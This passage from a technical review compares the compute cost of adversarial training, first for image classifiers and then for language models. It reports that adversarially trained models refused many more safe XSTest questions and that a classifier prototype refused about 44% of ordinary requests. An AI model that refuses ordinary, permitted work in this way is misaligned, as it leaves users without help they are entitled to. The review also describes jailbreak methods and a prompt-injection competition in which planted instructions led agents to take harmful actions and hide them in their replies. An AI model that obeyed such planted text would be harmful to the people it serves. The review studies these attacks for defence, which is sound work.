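| 50 million, WRN-28-10, 400 passes | 185 to 370% |
| 300 million, WRN-94-16, 500 million pictures processed | 4 to 9% |

The second row covers Wang and colleagues' set of a million EDM pictures, which they made by generating five million and keeping the 20% that a classifier labelled most confidently. Running the classifier on all five million takes very little compute, but filtering means generating five pictures for every one kept. In the third row, generation takes more compute than training because 400 passes use at most 14 million of the 50 million pictures. That is wasteful for a single run, but Wang and colleagues published their pictures, and later researchers, including Altstidl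 and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, reused them.

Using 10 denoising steps instead of 20 would also halve the cost of generation, and it lowers robust accuracy by only about half a point. Below 10 steps, quality falls quickly, and FID rises from 2.48 at 10 steps to 6.79 at 7 and 14.26 at 6.

### Extra gradients for auxiliary tasks

An auxiliary head is usually a small part of the network and adds little computation. Treating the losses separately adds more. If the task weights are fixed, training needs only one backward pass, on the weighted sum of the losses. MGDA, the rule GAT uses to choose new weights for every batch, needs a separate gradient of each loss with respect to the shared encoder's parameters.

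With one auxiliary task there are four losses. The same units give the following estimate for a training step with PGD-10:

| | Fixed weights | MGDA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the target task | 20 | 20 |
| Forward passes, clean and attacked | 2 | 2 |
| Backward passes | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 26 | 30 |

MGDA therefore adds about 15%, or about 30% if the program makes another backward pass for the weighted sum instead of combining the gradients it already has. Each further auxiliary task adds four units. Finding the weights takes almost no time because it needs only the dot products between the gradients.

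GAT's regularization term could add more computation. It is a function of two gradients, so lowering it by gradient descent means differentiating through the calculation of those gradients. That might take another 10 units, in which case a GAT step would need 50 to 70% more computation than one with fixed weights.

All of these figures are calculated, not measured. Ghamizi and colleagues list their hardware and the number of training passes but no running times. They compared methods using the same network and training protocol, which equalizes the number of passes but not the computation in each step. A pass with generated images takes the same computation as one without them, while a pass with GAT takes more, even though they present GAT as a way to avoid the heavy computation that comes with additional data.

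Other auxiliary signals add different amounts of computation. In the joint training by Hendrycks and colleagues, the network also processes rotated copies of each attacked picture, which adds about 40 to 50% to the computation per step, even if the attack ignores the rotation loss. The diffusion features that Huang and colleagues use need only one forward pass of a frozen network, which adds roughly 4%. With a million generated pictures, these features also halved the number of training passes needed for a given score, so they nearly halve the total computation. That assumes the team already has a suitable diffusion model, as it would if it had generated its own pictures.

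### How much more computation can achieve

Two groups have tried to predict how robust accuracy grows with computation. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using over 10,000 hours of GPU time. They varied the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the training set included a million DDPM pictures. They then took the best network at each level of computation and fitted a power law to its AutoAttack accuracy:

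$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times C^{0.01}$$

where C is the amount of computation, apparently in trillions of operations. With this exponent, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would take a network from 60% to 61.4%. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to the computation, with an exponent of 0.95.

Training a 76-layer network for 400 passes with TRADES took more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs. If each GPU drew 300 watts, the run used about 730 kilowatt-hours, cost about $87 in electricity and emitted about 410 kilograms of carbon dioxide, based on the group's figures for cooling, electricity prices and emissions. The electricity is cheap, but few academic groups can dedicate four GPUs for 16 days to each setting they want to try.

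The power law describes how robustness improves with computation when the training method and data stay the same, so it predicts poorly what better data can do. The WRN-70-16 that Debenedetti and colleagues trained for 400 passes had 59.92% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with the same kind of network, five times as many passes and 50 million EDM images. According to the power law, that improvement should have taken about 15 million times as much computation. Part of the difference arises because Debenedetti and colleagues' network scored more than 3.6 points lower than Gowal and colleagues had reported for the same settings, for reasons Debenedetti and colleagues could not find. Starting from the published score, the law would still predict nearly 40,000 times as much computation. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that additional computation improved robustness more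 with generated images, and they recommended more research on extra data.

### A scaling law that includes data quality

Bartoldson and colleagues built data quality into their law. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million weights, on between 5 and 100 million generated pictures, with almost no repeats. The pictures came from seven generator settings with FIDs between 1.65 and 35.54. With their fitted constants, the law is

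$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

where L is the TRADES loss on test pictures and F is the FID. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as it trains on more pictures. The third is a floor that remains with an infinite network and infinite data, and worse pictures raise it. To turn the loss into accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack, they fitted a straight line, 1.2575 − 0.7496L.

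For the leading network, with an average FID of about 1.74, the three terms are 0.059, 0.074 and 0.564. The law then predicts 73.5% accuracy against PGD, or about a point less under AutoAttack. The measured 73.71% under AutoAttack is slightly better, perhaps because one training picture in eight was real. The same formula shows what each improvement could add:

| Change to the leading network | Predicted accuracy against PGD |
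|---|---|
| None | 73.5% |
| Infinitely large network | 77.9% |
| Perfect generator (FID of 0) | 78.0% |
| Infinitely many pictures | 79.1% |
| Infinite network and pictures | 83.5% |
| Infinite network and pictures, perfect generator | 89.8% |

A perfect generator would thus help about as much as an infinitely large network. The law also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training pictures. The number of weights and the number of pictures should both grow roughly as the square root of the computation, so a team with 100 times the computation should use a network about ten times as large and train it on about ten times as many pictures.

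By this standard, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million on more images, and reached 71.59%. After training, the smaller network takes less than a third of the computation to run. The first halving of a network from its best size requires only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss.

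The predicted ceiling of about 90% is much less certain than these comparisons, because it comes from extending the fitted curve far beyond the experiments and depends on the form of the curve. A more flexible version of the law, which also fits the worst generator, has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the same conversion then gives a ceiling of about 87%.

Bartoldson and colleagues cite the similar figure in their small study of human performance as support, but the agreement may be partly luck, given the range of possible ceilings. The attacks targeted the network, so the study measures how many pictures remained recognizable to people rather than how well people would resist an attack designed for them. In 39% of the pictures judged invalid, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Leaving out all the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human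 average to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of about 17 points.

More computation alone will not close the gap with human performance. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with unlimited perfect data, a network would need about 10³⁰ operations to match humans, which would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024. That is roughly 700 million times the computation used for their own best network. They conclude that progress will have to come from more efficient training and better network designs.

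### Training on a billion pictures

Training at a much larger scale has brought larger gains on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang et al., 2024) trained a vision transformer with a billion weights on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion pictures from the web, compared with about a million in ImageNet. The network reached 71.0% under AutoAttack in the l-infinity norm, 11.4 points above the previous record. It also beat the previous records in the l2 norm by 14.2 points and in the l1 norm by 12.9.

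To keep the computation manageable, AdvXL divides training into a light first stage on the large collection and an intensive second stage. This order makes sense under the cost formula because nearly all the images belong to the first stage, so using smaller images or fewer attack steps there reduces the total computation most. The record result combines a much larger network with much more data, so we can't tell how much each contributed, and few groups could repeat the experiment to find out.

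Computation can also go into using a model instead of training it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tests this mostly on small vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. More computation at the time of use can improve performance on unaltered inputs without improving it under attack. The study proposes that the extra computation helps under attack if the model has already gained some ability in training to follow its security instructions on attacked inputs. It would then supplement adversarial training, not replace it, and the user would need it for every input.

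### Cheaper training and what it loses

The attack accounts for 20 of the 23 units in plain PGD-10 training, so shortening it is the obvious way to reduce computation. Single-step training needs only 5 units, 78% fewer. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used it to bring adversarial training to ImageNet, but the robustness gained was to single-step attacks. The paper also describes label leaking, in which networks did better on attacked pictures than on clean ones. The attack uses the true label to construct its change, and a single step does this so predictably that the network can learn to infer the label from the change.

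FAST, a later single-step method that starts from a random change, does give some robustness to PGD. Ghamizi and colleagues tested it with their auxiliary tasks and equal weights. With the animal-or-vehicle task, it reached 26.56% robust accuracy, compared with 32.16% for PGD training. FAST scored 5.6 points lower than PGD training with the rotation task and 1.2 points lower with jigsaw. These scores are all low and come from PGD-10, so they give only a rough idea of how much robustness FAST would lose in a well-tuned system.

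Using a small number of attack steps is a compromise. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) uses a two-step attack with an adjustable step size and trains for up to 300 passes. By the cost formula, those 300 passes take about as much computation as 91 with a ten-step attack. Choosing the best point in training for its larger networks still required a ten-step attack, because a one-step attack gave many candidates almost the same score.

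Training on fewer pictures also saves computation. Coreset methods look for a small subset whose gradients, suitably weighted, resemble those of the full set. Selecting the subset takes computation too, because the method has to examine every picture and do so again as the network changes. Suppose it keeps half the pictures, chooses again every ten passes, and needs as much computation for each selection as for one full pass. Ten passes over the subset, plus the selection, then take as much computation as six full passes, so the saving is 40% rather than 50%.

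Discarding pictures does less harm when they are easy to replace. Ghamizi and colleagues lost about 5 points of robust accuracy when they trained on half of CIFAR-10 without an auxiliary task. A good selection method should lose less than that, but the theory of robust generalisation suggests that real examples are already too few. Generated pictures are easier to give up. According to the law that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted, halving the number of pictures processed by their leading network would lower its robust accuracy by only about one point.

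Generating 500,000 pictures instead of 50 million takes 99% less compute and lowers accuracy by less than 2 points in a 400-pass run, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed for training. Selecting pictures carefully may not be worth the extra computation. Altstidl and colleagues chose one million pictures at random from five million and did about as well as with the full set, although they measured certified accuracy.

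### The routes compared

The table lists the main ways to increase robustness. Computation is given as a calculated ratio to that of adversarially training the same network without the added data or task. Gains are in percentage points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, except in the last row.

| Route | New labels from people | New real pictures | Training computation | Gain | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
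| Robust self-training | none | 500,000 | about 2 times | 6.5 | AutoAttack |
| BiaMAT with ImageNet | none, uses ImageNet's labels | over a million | depends on the batches | 2.7 | AutoAttack |
| 1 million EDM pictures, 400 passes | none | none | 1.2 to 1.4 times, with generation and filtering | 9.0 | AutoAttack |
| 20 million EDM pictures, 2,400 passes | none | none | over 6 times | 12.9 | AutoAttack |
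| Rotation as a joint task | none | none | 1.4 to 1.5 times | 5.6, or 1.2 with TRADES | PGD |
| ACL pre-training | none | none | an extra training run | 3.5, or 1.3 with a larger network | PGD |
| Diffusion features | none | none | about 1.04 times | 2.4, or 0.5 to 0.7 with generated pictures | AutoAttack |
| GAT, animal-or-vehicle task | one decision per class | none | 1.15 to 1.7 times | 5.5, or −1.9 with a larger network | AutoAttack |
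| AdvXL | none by hand | about a billion | far more | 11.4 | AutoAttack, ImageNet |

The two rows for EDM pictures are directly comparable because they share a network and a baseline of 54.37%. Most of the other gains can't be compared directly. GAT's gain of 5.5 points is over a baseline of only 27.01%, where improvement is much easier, and the gains measured under PGD might shrink under AutoAttack. AdvXL's gain is over an earlier record set by a different network, so it includes the effect of a larger model. The row for robust self-training compares two published networks of slightly different sizes.

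## Extra data and added objectives for language models

Developers also use extra training data and added losses to make language models harder to manipulate. The added loss mainly keeps the model useful while adversarial training teaches it to refuse harmful requests, whereas an auxiliary task in an image classifier is meant to improve robustness.

### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and attackers can't change a token by 8/255. They instead rewrite the request, and may change its wording, language and length. These changes have no small norm bound, so the model has to withstand a much wider range of inputs than an image classifier does.

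A robust image classifier must give a picture the same label before and after a small change. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a robust language model as one that does not produce harmful text, whatever the prompt. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to comply with a harmful request. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and a model that someone else is using reads and follows them.

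The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Another language model usually judges the answers, so the measured rate depends on the judge as well as the attack.

### Attacks written by people

The basic training data are harmful requests paired with refusals. A model could do perfectly on these by refusing everything, so developers add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from chemistry, where explaining the properties of household chemicals is acceptable but helping someone purify restricted chemicals is not.

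People can write harmful examples by red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained a classifier to reject any sentence that injured a character in a story. Starting from 166,210 labelled story excerpts, they added three sets of adversarial examples:

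- 1,492 that contractors wrote by hand;
- 12,514 paraphrases that the language model GPT-3 made from handwritten examples;
- 4,904 that contractors wrote with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

People labelled all of the examples. Only 21% of the paraphrases described an injury, compared with 62% of the tool-assisted examples. The model's examples were therefore plentiful but less often useful as attacks.

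Ziegler and colleagues removed an ordinary excerpt for every adversarial example they added, so any gain came from the kind of data, not the amount. After the classifier was trained on all three sets of adversarial examples, contractors could still find new failures, but each took 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool, and 44 instead of 20 without it. On ordinary text, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after this training.

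Sharma and colleagues had less success fine-tuning a language model on attacks that had worked. In their early experiments, the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code.

### A diffusion model that writes prompts

Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to poor coverage. Adversarial training usually looks for the worst change to each prompt in a fixed set, but the set leaves out many natural ways of making the same request. Models that resist elaborate attacks can therefore still fail when someone merely rewords or translates the request. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), adds prompts and then perturbs them:

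1. Take 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, each with a compliant answer.
2. Keep the answer fixed, and have a diffusion language model write 1,000 prompts that could have led to it.
3. Try these prompts on the model that will be trained, and keep the 16 per request that produce the most harmful answers.
4. Train on the resulting 1,600 prompts while an attack perturbs them.

An ordinary language model predicts an answer from a prompt. A diffusion language model learns prompts and answers together, so it can also fill in a missing prompt for a given answer.

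The fourth step uses continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). A network represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, and PGD can change these numbers just as it changes pixels. The changed embeddings need not correspond to any real text, so CAT avoids a slow search for words. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports that, in tests of a method that does search for text, updating the model took less than 3% of the computation and finding attacks took the rest.

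The adversarial loss in DAT is

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x+\delta)$$

where x is the prompt's embeddings, δ the change to them, y the harmful answer and y_refusal a refusal. The attack raises this loss by making the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. Training lowers it again by changing the weights θ. Hu and colleagues limit the number of attack steps but not the size of δ.

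They tested Meta's Llama3-8B on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark. GCG uses gradients to search for text to add to the request, PAIR has another language model rewrite the request, and BoN tries many random variations of it. Direct sampling generates several answers to the original request, and inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

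| Training | GCG | PAIR | BoN | Direct | Inpainting | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Perturbation only (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| Both (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |
| MixAT, text attacks and perturbation | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |

The diffusion prompts alone stopped most inpainting attacks but few BoN attacks. Perturbation alone stopped all BoN attacks but had little effect on inpainting. With both, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, using both lowered the figure to 18%, compared with 93% for CAT.

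The comparison favours DAT, because the inpainting test uses the same technique that produced DAT's training prompts. We can infer from the table that at least one of the other attacks succeeded on 8 to 18 of the 100 requests for DAT, 13 to 17 for CAT and 4 to 10 for MixAT, so DAT's large lead depends on the inpainting test. None of the five attacks separately tests translation, one of the failures that motivated DAT.

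Using 16 prompts per request instead of 1 lowered the success rate of inpainting attacks from 54% to 22%. Prompt quality mattered even more. With the 16 least effective of the 1,000 candidates, the rate was 61%, higher than with a single effective prompt.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the risk on real prompts differs from the risk on generated ones by at most 2Mε. M is an upper limit on the loss, and ε is the average total variation distance between real and generated prompts for a given answer. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For open-ended text it may be close to 1, and at 0.5 the bound allows a difference as large as M. The theorem also doesn't cover the selection of the best 16 prompts, which changes their distribution. The ablation is better evidence that the diffusion prompts help.

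### Keeping the model helpful

The simplest way to keep a model from refusing everything is to mix clean (unattacked) examples into its training data. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* tests a text-search method that trains on 80% attacked and 20% clean examples. Even with this mixture, Llama-3.1-8B needed smaller weight updates to keep its clean accuracy from collapsing.

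Hu and colleagues use a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary conversations. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\delta L_{\text{adv}}\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ret}}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where θ₀ stands for the weights before adversarial training and D_ret is the set of ordinary conversations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which TRADES uses to compare outputs for clean and attacked pictures, here compares two versions of the model on the same unattacked prompt.

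Suppose the original model answers an ordinary question with probability 90% and refuses with probability 10%. If adversarial training changes these to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. A larger weight λ preserves more of the original behaviour but makes new refusals harder to learn.

No single value of λ is correct, so Hu and colleagues varied it and the number of attack steps, and plotted robustness to inpainting against how often the model answered safe questions. DAT gave a better combination of the two than the earlier methods at every setting they tried. When they tuned DAT to answer nearly as many safe questions as the original model, it was still about as robust as the earlier methods, though again only against inpainting.

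XSTest measures over-refusal using safe questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones. The table gives the share of these questions that each model answered and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model and training | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama3-8B, diffusion prompts only | 53.6% | 64.4% |
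| Llama3-8B, DAT | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 46.4% | 77.3% |

The added loss preserved general knowledge almost completely, but the models refused many more safe questions. Ordinary conversations probably contain few questions that look dangerous, so the loss does little to keep the models answering such questions. Hu and colleagues describe DAT's helpfulness as competitive, but for Llama3-8B this is true only compared with other adversarially trained models. On Qwen2.5-14B, the share of safe questions answered was 8 points lower with DAT than with CAT.

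Circuit Breakers, a defence that changes how a model represents harmful content internally, scored 67.2% on XSTest with Llama3-8B. Its training data included XSTest, so the score may hide how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Adversarial training doesn't always need a separate set of ordinary conversations. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* includes a variant, CAPO, whose loss trains the model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. This loss already compares the new model with the original, which limits how far the model can drift. CAPO was more robust on average than R2D2, an earlier method that attacks with real text and needs ordinary data.

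### Synthetic data for a separate classifier

Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and trains classifiers to check its inputs and outputs. Sharma and colleagues did this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models produced most of the training data:

1. Researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmful and harmless kinds of content.
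2. A model without safety training wrote requests in each category, with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
4. Software multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques.
5. A language model invented further attacks, and the researchers added pools of harmless text.

The output classifier checks an answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token. Its training minimizes

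$$L = \sum_{t} L_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_t) + \lambda L_{\text{NTP}}$$

where y is the correct label for the whole answer, harmful or harmless, and p_t is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens. L_BCE is the two-class form of cross-entropy. L_NTP is the loss for predicting the next token, the task on which language models originally train. It serves as an auxiliary task that regularizes the classifier.

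Human red-teamers tried to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests, far too many for a public product.

A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, used smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless content. It reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5% on automatically generated attacks using techniques absent from its training data. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computation per answer. The evidence for this version comes from automated tests, since the long human red-teaming exercise targeted the prototype. Larger classifiers, more synthetic data and more ways of altering the examples all improved robustness.

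Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation in stages. An exchange classifier evaluates an answer together with the request, which makes coded answers easier to recognize. In the two-stage system, a small classifier screens exchanges and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the language model's internal activations and needs almost no extra computation. Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the available examples did not improve it.

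| System | Computation, relative to the older design | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the new design, though the design's saving in computation is much clearer.

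The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because it rests on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious failures. One failure in about 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the older design's rate. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions from the final system. With considerable effort and automated tools, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, which work on most questions in a domain.

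### What human attacks cost

Synthetic data reduce the need for human examples, but developers still pay people to look for failures that the synthetic data miss. Two large public competitions have tested agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a challenge held in March and April 2025 with a prize pool of $171,800. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later three-week competition on planted instructions.

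| Project | People | Effort | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | over 100 labellers | 13 to 44 minutes per failure found | wages unknown |
| Sharma and colleagues, prototype | about 183 active red-teamers | about 4,720 hours | $95,000 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, final system | not stated | about 1,736 hours | not stated |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 participants | 271,588 attempts | $40,000 in prizes |

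The Redwood project needed labour for much more than writing training data. Finding the roughly 1,330 confirmed failures when testing its four classifiers with the tool would have taken about 290 to 580 hours, at 13 to 26 minutes per failure. Contractors also labelled 100,033 ordinary excerpts at least twice each to measure how often the classifiers failed without an attack.

Anthropic paid red-teamers about $20 per estimated hour for the prototype, but the hours are uncertain, so the rate could be anywhere from $13 to $29. Red-teamers earned up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions they got the model to answer, so many probably received little or nothing.

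The prompt-injection competition cost much less per attack, at about $4.60 in prize money for each of the 8,648 successful attacks, not counting the organisers' work or the participants' unpaid time. To count as successful, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all the scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

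These rates can't be compared with those in the DAT experiments, which count a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. A failure rate of 0.5% per attempt would still give an attacker about 100 successes in 20,000 attempts. But participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, information that real attackers often wouldn't have.

Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and published 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen but on no closed model. Such collections go out of date as models and attacks change. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, held further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). AI developers are also sponsoring a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents.

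### Whether larger models or more adversarial data help

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger language models are more robust. They trained models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters to classify text, for tasks such as detecting spam, and attacked them by adding text to the input. Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

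Adversarial data helped more reliably. In each round of training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to create 200 new examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and clean data. Five rounds lowered the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks, usually without reducing clean accuracy. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but used more computation overall because each round required more.

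Attackers also benefit from more computation. When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attack success rate rose at every model size studied. An attacker could therefore maintain the same success rate while increasing computation more slowly than the defender. This advantage shrank as models grew, so sufficiently large models might eventually favour the defender if the trend continues beyond the sizes tested.

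The gains also depended on which attacks the training data contained. Models trained against text added at the end of a prompt resisted a weaker attack of the same kind. When the attacker inserted the text slightly earlier, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When the text came at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and also finds that the benefit of a larger model depends on the attack. It reports that safety got worse after two common later stages of training, one based on preferences between answers and the other on rewards for answers that a program can check. Developers therefore need to repeat robustness tests after these stages, even if an earlier version passed.
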